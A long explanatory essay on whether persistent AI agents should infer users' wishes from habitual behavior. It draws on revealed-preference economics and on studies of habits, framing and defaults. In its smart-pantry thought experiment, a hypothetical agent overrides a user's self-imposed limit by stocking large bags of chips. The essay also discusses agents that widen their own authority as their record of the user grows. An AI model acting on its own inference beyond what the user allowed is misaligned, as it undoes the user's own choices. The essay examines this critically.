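# Should AI agents infer what users want from their habits?

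## The inference from habit to goal

A persistent agent is an AI system that remembers a user across sessions and acts on the user's behalf. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for each question, it can order the usual groceries or follow up on an unanswered email without being told to. To do that, it must estimate what the user wants, and the most readily available evidence is what the user has done before.

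Economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They usually judge whether a policy serves people by looking at what those people choose, but this is difficult when the choices are inconsistent, as when a shopper picks one option on Monday and another on Tuesday because someone rearranged the shelf. Behavioral welfare economics evaluates outcomes for such people. An agent that has a year of someone's shopping history and can make purchases faces the same problem.

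### Persistent agents in late 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, to adults in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent remembers details that a user mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, propose a menu for a dinner party, and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. It keeps working after the user closes the app, checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase, and deletes specific memories on request. The grocery list is a small example of inferring a goal from behavior, since the agent treats saving the video as a sign that the user wants to cook the dish.

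OpenAI's agents, which the company calls dots, followed at the end of that month. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI first limited them to Pro subscribers, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. A dot starts with what ChatGPT has already stored about the user and, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, "learns how you like to work". ChatGPT's memory covers preferences, projects and constraints. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by Reece (2026), a background process named "dreaming" draws on many conversations, even if the user never asks ChatGPT to remember anything. Users can read and edit the resulting summary. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of what a dot does unasked. It finds that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300, checks the store's price-match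 policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Anthropic has a similar product in research preview, Claude Duet, which handles the user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups. All these companies let users decide how much the agent may do alone. Siegler (2026) writes in *Profoundly Proactive* that many early adopters have their agents carry out certain trusted tasks automatically in the background.

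The companies want agents to do much more than run errands. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo compared agents to human staff, writing that wealthy people have always had assistants who understand their preferences and anticipate their needs. A good human assistant does infer a lot from habit, but a made-up kitchen appliance shows why it is hard to say what makes such an inference good.

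### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that observes what its owner eats. Its makers promise that it will learn her preferences and keep the kitchen stocked to match. In this example, they profit only if she enjoys the pantry over the long run, so that she buys another or recommends it to friends, and nobody gains from selling her extra food.

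The pantry mostly works very well. The staples never run out, and it always orders the milk, which a human shopper might forget. It even orders samples of foods the owner has never heard of, and she turns out to like them.

She eats Doritos whenever they are in front of her, and she knows this about herself. She didn't want to give up chips altogether, so before the pantry arrived she kept only a few small bags in the house, and this compromise worked. But the pantry's record of what she eats shows chips disappearing fast, so it gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, and then stocks more large ones. She ends up eating far more chips than she wants to. She wouldn't pay anything for the appliance, and might even want it taken away.

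The pantry worked correctly. It predicted that the owner would eat the chips, and she did. The usual complaint about recommendation software, that a company is exploiting its customers for attention or money, doesn't apply here. The purchase history had always included the small bags, which the owner bought to limit herself. But in a log of purchases and empty packets, that limit looks much like a shopper repeatedly underestimating how many chips she needs.

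Kleinberg and colleagues use the story to introduce a general argument that software for predicting behavior often serves goals that depend on a mental state behind that behavior. The pantry story is also useful beyond that argument because many separate things might have gone wrong in it.

In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK describes a real smart pantry of sorts. Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten he owned, so he is building an agent named Pantry Brain on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own hardware. Pantry Brain scans barcodes, tracks expiry dates and reminds him to use things up. Kurian supplied the goal himself, whereas the fictional pantry has to infer its owner's goal from what she eats and then spends her money based on that inference.

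### Choice, preference and welfare

A choice is the selection of one option from those available. A person who takes a small bag when the only alternative is nothing has made a different choice from a person who takes the small bag over a large one. A preference is a ranking of options. For any two options, the person ranks one above the other or rates them equal. The ranking is also consistent, so if chips rank above fruit and fruit above crackers, chips rank above crackers. Welfare is how well things go for the person. Economists usually judge it by the person's own preferences, so a mistake about those preferences can lead to a mistake about welfare.

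People use "preference" to mean two different things. A revealed preference is the ranking an observer attributes to a person because it would explain their choices. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a survey or an answer to a question. Large bags of chips rank near the top of the pantry owner's revealed preference, but if anyone had asked her, she would have stated a preference for a few small ones.

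Kleinberg and colleagues use the word in another sense, to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They add that nobody can hope to measure these "true preferences", or perhaps even say what they are.

In engineering, preference learning means estimating what a person wants from data such as choices, ratings or instructions. A system that counts empty snack packets and one that reads a shopping list both do this, but from different evidence. Much of the evidence available to a persistent agent is habitual behavior. A habit is a learned response that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation, such as opening a bag of snacks after coming home and sitting down in the kitchen.

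### Why economists start from choice

The idea of revealed preference goes back to a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody had managed to measure. By the 1930s many economists had settled for ranking satisfaction instead of measuring it, but they still explained purchases by what went on in the consumer's mind. Samuelson wanted to start with what an observer can record, such as prices and the quantities people buy.

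His construction is short. Suppose that at prices *p* a shopper buys basket *x*, and that another basket *y* would have cost no more:

*p · y ≤ p · x*

A shopper who buys *x* when she could have afforded *y* reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Suppose chips cost $2 a bag and fruit $3, and the pantry's owner spends $18 on six bags of chips and two of fruit. She could have bought two bags of chips and four of fruit for $16, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more chips over the healthier one. Samuelson also required that she never buy *y* at prices where she could have afforded *x*, and later economists built tests of consistency on that condition.

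The preference is a compact description of what the shopper buys, not of what she feels or intends. If the description holds up, it also predicts what she will buy when prices change. The approach was attractive because it could be tested. An economist who says that a consumer maximizes satisfaction can reconcile the claim with almost any purchase by changing the assumptions about what satisfies her, whereas observed purchases can violate Samuelson's condition.

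Samuelson was describing demand, and he wrote in the same paper that his theory of consumer behavior left the problem of welfare untouched. The idea that people are better off with what they reveal a preference for came from elsewhere in economics. An agent's designers need that idea, because a pantry that only forecast what its owner would eat would have no reason to order anything.

### The case for watching behavior

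Designers still have good reasons to start from behavior. The most practical is that it requires no effort from the user. Purchases are logged automatically, while every question takes a little of the attention that the user hoped to save by having an agent. People would soon stop using a pantry that sent them a questionnaire about each item on the shelf. Kleinberg and colleagues, who want companies to ask people more often, concede that surveys cost more than tracking clicks and cannot reach the same scale.

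Behavior also has consequences. A shopper pays for her food and has to eat it or throw it away. Someone who tells an interviewer that she plans to live on lentils loses nothing if she doesn't, and may be describing the person she would like to appear to be.

Another worry is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Anyone who sets aside what a person chose has to replace it with something, most likely their own view of how that person should live. Suppose the manufacturer had built a pantry that refused to stock chips. Many owners want chips without compromise or regret, and they would have bought an appliance that enforced an engineer's idea of a good diet. Deferring to choice protects these owners, and it means engineers don't have to judge what other people should eat.

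Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones, sometimes by a wide margin, when people have had practice in predictable surroundings. A cook's weekly routine may reflect knowledge about her time, her budget and her children that she could not write down if asked. Asking is also limited by what the user knows. The pantry's owner could not have requested the new foods she came to like, because she didn't know they existed.

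So the case is a serious one, and for the milk it is probably enough.

### Six premises

An agent that acts on a user's habit relies on a chain of six assumptions that its designers seldom write down.

1. *What a user repeatedly does, the user chooses.* The owner finishes a bag of chips most evenings. The pantry counts each evening as a selection of chips over everything else on the shelf.

2. *The choices fit one ranking.* Her selections on a tired Tuesday and on a Saturday morning, from a full shelf and from a nearly empty one, all come from a single ordering of foods.

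3. *That ranking, cleared of mistakes, is what the user wants.* A mistake is a choice that the analyst sets aside as evidence, on a stated ground such as misinformation. If the owner once bought a bag because the label misdescribed the flavor, that purchase drops out. The ranking that explains the rest is her preference, and satisfying it makes her better off.

4. *The agent can recover it from the record.* The log of purchases, meals and empty packets contains enough to tell her ranking apart from the others she might have had.

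5. *The agent's own conduct does not alter it.* Her taste for chips would be the same if the pantry had bought small bags, or carrots. The pantry measures the taste and has no hand in making it.

6. *Knowing it entitles the agent to act, and to act more widely as its record grows.* Delegated authority is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking the user first. On this premise a correct estimate of what the owner wants is itself permission to buy it, and a year of correct milk orders is a reason to let the pantry choose the snacks, and later perhaps to manage the food budget.

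The first five claims are about the owner, her record and the pantry's effect on her. The sixth is about permission, and a person could accept the other five and still reject it. A friend may know exactly what someone would order at a restaurant without having any right to use their credit card.

When the pantry orders milk, all six seem harmless. When it orders the large bags, at least one of them fails, but several explanations fit the story. Perhaps the owner ate chips in the evening by reflex and never chose them in any sense that matters. Perhaps she ranks her options one way in the shop and another on the sofa. She may have a single settled preference for moderation and have lapsed from it when she ate the chips. A record of empty packets may not be enough to tell a lapse from a love of chips. The large bags themselves may have changed how much she ate, so that the pantry was partly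 recording the effects of its own purchases. Or the pantry may have been right about her tastes, but nobody had given it permission to undo an arrangement she had made with herself.

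## Habits: repeated behavior without a fresh choice

The first premise is that users choose what they repeatedly do. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) lists a similar one among the premises of standard welfare economics: people's preferences determine their choices, so that when they choose, they seek whatever they judge most beneficial. That premise applies only when people choose, and a repeated action may not involve a choice.

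Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who wants to get into a building and heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovations. An agent with his phone's location history would have correctly predicted that he would walk to that door, but would have been wrong to conclude that he preferred it to an open one.

### How habits form

According to *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016), habits usually begin with a goal. Someone who wants coffee takes out a filter, measures the grounds and gets her coffee. Each repetition strengthens the link in her memory between the filter and the next movement, and the reward helps to reinforce it. Eventually, seeing the filter brings that movement to mind, and she measures the grounds without deciding to.

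Wood and Rünger define a habit by two features: a recurring cue triggers it, and it does not respond to short-term changes in the person's goals. She keeps doing it for a while even if she no longer values the result or the action no longer produces it.

Psychologists test for the second feature by making a reward less desirable. They train people to pick a certain food whenever an image appears, let them eat that food until they want no more, and show the image again. People with a lot of training still pick the food. One explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards. It says that a planning system works out where each action will lead at the time of the choice, while a habit system relies on values it learned earlier by trial and error, which hardly change when the person is full. This explanation may not be right, since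 people who rely more on stored values in laboratory tasks don't seem to form stronger habits.

When researchers asked people to record once an hour what they were doing, about 43% of the actions were things they did almost daily and usually in the same context. That figure measures repetition, and people surely chose some of those actions afresh, but they often reported that they weren't thinking about what they were doing. Wood and Rünger also cite a review of 64 studies in which intentions predicted occasional actions, such as getting a flu shot, better than actions that people can repeat regularly, such as wearing a seat belt. An agent has the fullest records of the actions people repeat regularly.

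### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues spoiled the reward outside the laboratory. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn and asked them to rate 15 minutes of movie trailers, supposedly for a study of personality and taste in films. Each person was randomly given popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how often they ate popcorn at the movies.

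People disliked the stale popcorn, rating it 2.7 on average on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for the fresh. Those with strong popcorn habits disliked it as much as everyone else. They still ate around 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale, while people with weak habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale.

Another 60 people watched music videos in a campus meeting room, where nobody was used to eating popcorn. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. In a second study, with 89 people in the cinema, the researchers put a handle on the box so that some people had to eat with their less practiced hand. Strong-habit eaters who used their usual hand again ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, while those who used the other hand ate less of the stale popcorn.

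The evidence is modest. The key result, the combined effect of habit, setting and freshness, only just reached statistical significance in the first study (p = 0.043). "The same amount" means that the researchers couldn't detect a difference. They estimated that strong-habit eaters in the cinema ate 10 points less of the stale popcorn, and a drop of 20 is also consistent with the data. The people in the meeting room had answered flyers, so they may have differed from the moviegoers in other ways. Still, the pattern matches the laboratory work on spoiled rewards.

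An agent that recorded only the empty boxes would conclude that these people enjoyed what they ate, and the eaters might well have agreed. In a pilot study, Neal and colleagues asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, and 17 said roughly that it tastes good. Wood and Rünger report that people with stronger habits are more certain of their intentions and see their behavior as more guided by goals, even though intentions are especially poor predictors of strongly habitual behavior. People notice that they do something often and conclude that they must have meant to. The agent infers intention from repetition in the same way, so a user who agrees with it may not be providing much independent evidence.

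### Other reasons for the same record

Suppose a user buys the same coffee every Monday. She may buy it because she likes it best, in which case she would stop if the roaster ruined the beans.

She may instead have adopted the routine on purpose, deciding once to buy this coffee so that she wouldn't have to keep choosing. On any given Monday she gives it no more thought than the popcorn eaters gave their popcorn, but she is still following a decision she made. Buying small bags of chips was once this sort of routine for the pantry's owner.

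Addiction is partly habit. Wood and Rünger describe a shift from taking a drug for pleasure to seeking it whenever familiar cues appear. The drug also produces cravings and weakens the person's ability to do anything else. She may no longer like the drug and may fully intend to quit, but in a purchase log it would look like the thing she wants most.

Or she would rather have a different coffee, but changing the order is a nuisance. The time, money or effort she must give up to change is called a switching cost. If she has weighed that cost against the better coffee and decided not to switch, she has made a choice, but it is better evidence of whether she thinks switching is worth the trouble than of which coffee she would rather drink.

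These explanations call for different behavior from an agent. If the user likes the coffee, the agent should keep buying it. If she has adopted a routine, the agent should keep buying the coffee without asking her about it. If she is avoiding a nuisance, the agent can offer to deal with the nuisance for her.

### Staying in the same insurance plan

Many large American employers offer a choice of health insurance plans, and an employee who does nothing often stays in last year's plan. She may stay because she likes the plan or because she never looked at the others. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (Handel, 2014) explains how Handel separated these two reasons using six years of data on about 8,000 employees of one large firm.

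Midway through that period, the firm replaced most of its plans and required everyone to make an active choice. Handel could see what people picked that year, when they had no old plan to fall back on. In later years, they could again keep their plan by doing nothing, while premiums changed a lot.

He also compared new employees with those hired a year earlier. In the second year after the change, the more comprehensive coverage became $2,000 more expensive relative to the other plans. People who joined that year had to choose at the new prices, while those who had joined a year earlier could keep the plans they had, which for many was the comprehensive coverage. Each group had about 1,500 people, with almost identical demographics, but the newcomers were much less likely to choose the comprehensive coverage.

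If an analyst treated every renewal as a fresh choice, the earlier group would appear to value comprehensive coverage far more than the newcomers did, perhaps because they were more afraid of large medical bills. *Health Insurance for Humans* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) notes that economists typically estimate people's attitudes to risk from their choice of plan. These estimates go wrong if poor information or the expected hassle of a plan also affects the choice.

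Handel estimates that inertia cost these employees an average of $2,032 a year, though the figure depends on his model of their health risks and attitudes to risk. His "inertia" covers both people who never reconsidered and people who found switching burdensome. For the second group, avoiding that burden may have been worth some of the money, but $2,032 is a lot to pay to avoid paperwork.

An agent shouldn't necessarily move everyone to a better plan. Handel simulated a policy that reduced inertia by three-quarters. Healthier employees left the comprehensive plan, its premiums rose, and eventually hardly anyone enrolled in it. Overall welfare fell by more than $100 per family per year. An agent with many users in the same insurance pool could have a similar effect, even if each switch looked sensible for the user who made it.

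### Forty reorders

Counting repeats as choices can go badly wrong even in a simple case. Suppose a user chooses coffee brand A over brand B once, and then reorders A 40 times with one tap. Let *a* and *b* be what a pack of each is worth to her in dollars, after subtracting its price. Switching costs her *k*, for the trouble of finding B, checking the size and changing her saved order. If she weighs up each order separately, she sticks with A whenever

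*b − a ≤ k*

A reorder therefore shows only that B isn't better than A by more than *k*. If *k* is $2, B might be worth $1.50 more to her per pack, and she would still reorder A. The agent can infer no tighter limit from the fortieth reorder than from the first. A user who planned ahead would weigh the one-time cost of switching against the gain on all her later packs, so staying with A would imply a lower limit. If she considered ten packs, the limit would be 20 cents a pack, but further reorders under the same conditions wouldn't lower it either.

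Now consider a learner that treats all 41 orders as independent choices. It starts out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer A or B, and it assumes that people pick the brand they prefer four times out of five. After the first order, the odds that she prefers A are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Each later order multiplies the odds by four:

*4⁴¹ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 1*

A learner that took the switching cost into account would stay at 80%. A user who preferred B but would gain less than $2 a pack by switching would tap "reorder" every time, just as a user who preferred A would, so the 40 taps can't help distinguish them. All the evidence about A and B came from the first order, when B may have been out of stock.

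If the taps are habitual, the agent learns even less. The inequality depends on the user having compared the brands and decided that B wasn't worth the trouble. If she sees the reorder button and taps it without thinking about B, her tap sets no limit on how much better B might be.

More orders would help if switching were sometimes easier. Write *k₁* to *k₄₀* for the cost of switching on each occasion. If her tastes stay the same and she considers both brands each time, the whole record shows that

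*b − a ≤ the smallest of k₁, k₂, …, k₄₀*

Suppose the app one day shows both brands side by side, and she can order either with one tap. If she looks at both and picks A, that order is better evidence of her taste than the other 39 reorders combined.

An agent also changes *k*, because once it handles the shopping, switching brands takes the user almost no effort. If the agent keeps buying A because she always did, it may be continuing a habit she kept only because switching was inconvenient.

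### Commuters after a strike

A two-day strike in February 2014 closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, forcing many people to try an alternative to their usual commute. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used fare-card data to track 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. Before the strike, 6,946 of them had made exactly the same journey on every working morning in the data.

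The researchers checked these 6,946 people again on the last working day in their data, eight days after the strike. The share traveling differently was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during the strike than among the rest. Some of that gap may exist because people who switched during the strike change routes more readily anyway. When the researchers instead compared people by whether their usual station had closed, the gap was 2.6 points. They think that figure is too low because the comparison counts people whose interchange station closed as unaffected.

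Larcom and colleagues think commuters switched because they learned something, not because their habits changed, which they say takes much longer than two days. The Underground map distorts distances, and commuters from the areas it distorts most were generally more likely to change their journeys. Lines also differ in speed, which the map doesn't show. The commuters who switched had been repeating a route that worked without finding out whether another was better.

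Perhaps the commuters had judged that looking for an alternative wasn't worth the effort. According to a rough calculation in the working paper, that would make sense only if trying the most promising alternative for a single day cost a commuter more than £380. In the version published in 2017, Larcom and colleagues still concluded that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behavior.

However, a large majority of commuters went back to their habitual route after the strike forced them to look for alternatives. The strike days were crowded and slow, so they weren't a fair test of other routes, and some commuters had few alternatives anyway.

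### The case for continuing habits

Those returning commuters support a good reply to the points above. Habits grow out of actions that brought rewards, and the goals behind them often last. Someone who formed a coffee habit because she wanted coffee probably still wants it. Her habit draws on hundreds of mornings' experience and saves her from having to decide again each day.

Habits are also useful when people are least able to plan. Wood and Rünger describe research in which the more people under stress tried to engage the brain systems for deliberate control, the worse they did on a task. Repetition can also be valuable in itself. Students who keep choosing the same classroom seat feel more comfortable and more in control, even if they first picked it at random. An agent that kept proposing better seats would misunderstand what students get from keeping the same one.

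A user may well want her agent to continue a habit that she never thinks about, as is probably true of the milk order. The case for continuing it is weaker when something has changed since the habit formed, such as the price, the product or the user's own aims. Wood and Rünger say that when people infer a goal from a habit, they may be right about why it began and wrong about why it continues. For an agent, when the user last actually compared her options can therefore matter more than how many times she has repeated the behavior since.

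### Telling the cases apart

A disruption can help show whether a user wants what she habitually does, because it removes the cues for the habit. Neal and colleagues cite research in which people who moved house became freer to act on their goals. If a user moves to another city and still makes the same breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, her old surroundings can't fully explain the habit. If she stops making it and doesn't miss it, she wanted it less than her long record before the move suggested.

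If a user learns that her insurance premium has risen by $2,000, compares the plans and then renews, her renewal is much better evidence of what she wants than if she had ignored the email about the increase. The agent can't assume that she compared the plans just because it sent her the figures. In experiments that Wood and Rünger review, people with strong travel habits looked up less information and considered fewer alternatives. When researchers drew their attention to the decision, these people chose other options more often for a while, then went back to their habitual choice.

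The most direct way to check whether a habit reflects what the user wants is to let them switch at no extra expense or effort, for example by showing the two brands side by side. A user who looks at both can then compare them instead of tapping the usual one out of habit. Agent researchers have started to test related distinctions. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats a habit's scope, exceptions, expiry and endorsement by the user as separate things for an agent to infer.

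An addicted smoker may move house, read the health warnings, have nicotine gum within reach, and still smoke while wishing she could stop. Persistence through such changes is evidence that a behavior isn't merely left over from old cues or prices, but it doesn't show that the user is glad of it.

Even when choosing takes no effort, the way options are displayed can affect what a user picks. If brand A is already ticked, a user who confirms the order may prefer A or may just have accepted the default.

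## Choices that change with the frame

A shopper buying coffee might confirm brand A when the app has already ticked A, and brand B when it has ticked B. Even if she reads the screen and decides each time, her two orders don't fit a single ranking of the brands. This is a problem for the second premise, that all of a user's choices come from one ranking.

### The weak axiom

Samuelson's condition on purchases has a more general form, called the weak axiom of revealed preference, that doesn't mention prices. For someone who picks one option at a time, it requires that if she ever chooses *x* when *y* is available, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

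*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) has an everyday violation. A diner who can have apple pie or brownies takes the pie. When he hears that there is also crème caramel, he takes the brownies. Writing *c* for what he chooses from a set of options, the record is

*c*({pie, brownies}) = pie

*c*({pie, brownies, crème caramel}) = brownies

He chose pie over brownies the first time and brownies over pie the second, so no single ranking of the desserts fits both choices, wherever it places the crème caramel, which he never ordered.

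Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that if an observer knows what a person would pick from every possible set of options, the choices fit a ranking exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom. An agent sees choices from only a few of those sets, and such a record can satisfy the axiom and still fit no ranking. Suppose the diner takes pie over brownies on Monday, brownies over crème caramel on Tuesday, and crème caramel over pie on Wednesday. No two of these choices conflict, but together they form a circle. Economists have stronger axioms that also rule out circles.

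### Adding the frame to the record

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that can affect what someone chooses without changing the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write a choice as *c(A, f)*, where *A* is the set of options and *f* is the frame. Their examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot and an online retailer's default option.

In one of their models, a person takes the default if its value to her, plus a bonus for being the default, is at least as high as the value of anything else. Suppose brand A is worth $5 to the shopper, brand B is worth $6, and the bonus is $2. When the app ticks A, she compares $7 with $6 and takes A. When it ticks B, she compares $8 with $5 and takes B:

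*c*({A, B}, A ticked) = A

*c*({A, B}, B ticked) = B

B is worth a dollar more to her than A, but an observer who didn't know about the ticks would see her buy A on some days and B on others, and might conclude that she didn't care which she got.

Recording *f* removes the violation whenever the choices within each frame fit a ranking. Her choices do, but each position of the tick gives a different ranking, so the second premise is still false. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that such sensitivity to context means either that people lack coherent, stable aims or that their choices are only loosely connected to those aims. Which ranking should count toward her welfare is a separate question.

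Some violations remain even when the frame is recorded. Suppose a shopper looks only at the first two results on a page, which always lists A, then B, then C. She likes C best and A least. From the full page she takes B, because she doesn't see C. When A is out of stock, she sees B and C and takes C. Salant and Rubinstein treat the number of options she considers as the frame, but that number was two both times, so recording it doesn't resolve the conflict between her choices. The conflict disappears only if the log records which products she looked at.

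Frames can also explain too much. Salant and Rubinstein show that if nobody observes the frames and nothing limits how they work, some set of frames can account for any pattern of choices. An agent that recorded everything would have a similar problem. If the frame included the exact second and the phone's battery level, no two choices would share a frame, so no record could violate the axiom. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which features count as frames, and those features have to recur.

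Frames also can't include anything that changes what the user gets. Coffee that arrives tomorrow is a different option from the same coffee in two weeks, even if the app shows the date in small print. Salant and Rubinstein limit frames to information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options.

### Four causes of an inconsistent record

Suppose a user has bought brand A 24 times and brand B 16 times, and the app preselected each brand for 20 of the 40 orders. At least four explanations fit those totals.

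She may prefer A slightly and make random errors, such as tapping the wrong picture. In that case she would have bought A about 12 times out of 20 whichever brand the app had ticked. More orders would make her preference clearer, because random errors average out. The agent should buy A and give little weight to the occasional B.

Or her choice may depend mainly on which brand the app ticks. Perhaps she bought A all 20 times when the app ticked it, but only 4 times out of 20 when it ticked B. Averaging her orders would then mostly measure the app's settings. If the app had ticked A for 30 of the 40 orders, she would have bought A 32 times instead of 24 at the same rates, with no change in her tastes. The agent should show her both brands with nothing ticked.

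Her taste may have changed. If she bought A for the first 24 orders and B for the last 16, each set of orders fits a ranking, but the earlier ranking is out of date. An agent that averaged the whole record would keep buying a coffee she had stopped liking, so it should give recent orders more weight. Giving them more weight would be wrong if she went back and forth between the two. In a 2016 article, the economist Douglas Bernheim describes a view that different versions of a person's preferences can coexist as well as replace one another.

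Lastly, she may have a reason the log doesn't include. Perhaps B is decaffeinated, and she bought it in the 16 weeks when her father was staying. Her ranking is then stable, but it depends on who is drinking the coffee. Averaging her orders or favoring recent ones would get this wrong, because the agent needs to know about her father.

### The last apple

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, used the example of a dinner guest to show how hard such reasons are to detect. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) describes it. When the fruit basket reaches the guest, one apple is left. She would like it but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

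Let *x* be taking nothing, *y* the apple, and *z* a second apple. Her choices are

*c*({*x*, *y*}) = *x*

*c*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = *y*

This is the same pattern as the pie and the brownies. It violates the weak axiom, but her behavior is not confused.

Bossert and Suzumura restore consistency by recording the norm along with the choices. They list which options a norm forbids taking from which sets, in this case *y* from {*x*, *y*}. They then require only that each choice be at least as good as every other option the norm allows. A guest who prefers an apple to nothing meets this requirement at both dinners.

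To an agent, the guest's record looks just like a framing effect. If the agent logged the number of apples as *f*, the violation would disappear, as it did when the log included the tick. But the agent should treat the two cases differently. It makes sense to find out which coffee the shopper would order if the app ticked nothing. If the agent treated the nearly empty basket as a similar distortion and asked the host for the last apple on the guest's behalf, it would embarrass the guest. By Salant and Rubinstein's definition, the number of apples isn't a frame, because it is relevant to what she should do. However, the agent can apply that definition only if it already knows that she cares about manners.

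In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on which norms their method can include, so an analyst could explain any choice by assuming a norm that forbids every option the person didn't choose. One safeguard is to check what else the norm predicts. A guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness should usually leave the last slice of cake too, and should be willing to finish the apples when she is alone at home. If she behaves otherwise, politeness probably isn't the reason. An agent could also ask her why she left the apple.

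Sen gives another example, in which a person learns something from the options themselves. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what she believes about the host. A user might similarly abandon an order for vitamins when the website offers to sell her antibiotics without a prescription. An agent that recorded only the abandoned order could wrongly conclude that she no longer wanted vitamins.

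### Defaults in retirement saving

Some of the best evidence on framing comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Employees pay in part of their salary, with tax advantages, and the employer often adds money. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its default. Until April 1998, employees joined the plan only if they signed up. From then on, the company enrolled new hires unless they opted out. It put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

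Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37% were in the plan, compared with 86% in the later group.

The groups were not randomly assigned. The company had also just dropped a one-year waiting period, so the earlier group had been eligible for only three months at that point. But a year later, that group's participation was still only 49%. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned defaults to employees in Afghanistan who had a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrollment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50% to whatever employees saved.

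In the American plan, some 61% of the later hires had exactly the company's default, 3% of pay in the money market fund. About 1% of the employees hired earlier had picked that combination. The default also seems to have lowered some people's saving. Madrian and Shea calculate that if it had only brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the later hires would have been contributing 3%, but 65% were.

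An agent that inferred preferences from these accounts would conclude that most of the later hires liked cautious investments and low contributions, even though the accounts mainly reflected what their employer had picked. The agent also couldn't apply the same correction to everyone, because the share of later hires who kept the full default differed by income. It was 74% among those earning under $20,000 and 30% among those earning between $70,000 and $79,000.

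Part of the effect may not be framing in the strict sense. Madrian and Shea also looked at longer-serving employees, whom the company never enrolled automatically and who had to pick their own fund. Those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who joined before it. Madrian and Shea consider the most plausible explanation to be that some employees took the default for new hires as investment advice. If so, the default gave them a reason to choose the fund, even if the company never meant it as a recommendation.

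### Whether the effect lasts

Among the automatically enrolled participants, the share with the full default fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed savers for longer at nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

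A simple projection from the first year suggested that these policies would raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the researchers' fullest long-run estimate was 0.6%. One reason is that employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up. At one firm, automatic enrollment initially raised total contributions by 2.3% of income, but the difference had shrunk to 0.6% by the end of the first year.

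Much of the remaining shrinkage has little to do with framing. People changed jobs, sometimes before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and cashed out 42% of their balances when they left. So the drop from 2.6% to 0.6% doesn't mean the default lost three-quarters of its influence on what people chose.

Still, people don't accept every default. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees let their contributions rise on the first scheduled date, although they didn't have to change any settings to do so. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) also finds that the early gains from automatic enrollment shrink between 12 and 36 months. Its model reproduces the pattern with a switching cost of about $250.

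A contribution rate that someone has kept since her first week is therefore weak evidence of what she wants. If she changed it in her second year, the new rate is better evidence, although the default may still have influenced it. Madrian and Shea found that even people who had changed part of the default were unusually likely to keep the rest.

### Afriat's efficiency index

An agent could try to measure how inconsistent a user is. A widely used index, which the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s, measures how much an analyst would have to shrink a shopper's budgets to make her purchases consistent with one another.

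In the first week, the pantry's owner spent $18 on six bags of chips and two of fruit, when two bags of chips and four of fruit would have cost $16. Suppose that in the second week chips fall from $2 to $1, fruit stays at $3, and she buys the basket with more fruit for $14, although the other would have cost $12. She has then chosen each basket once when the other was cheaper, which violates the weak axiom.

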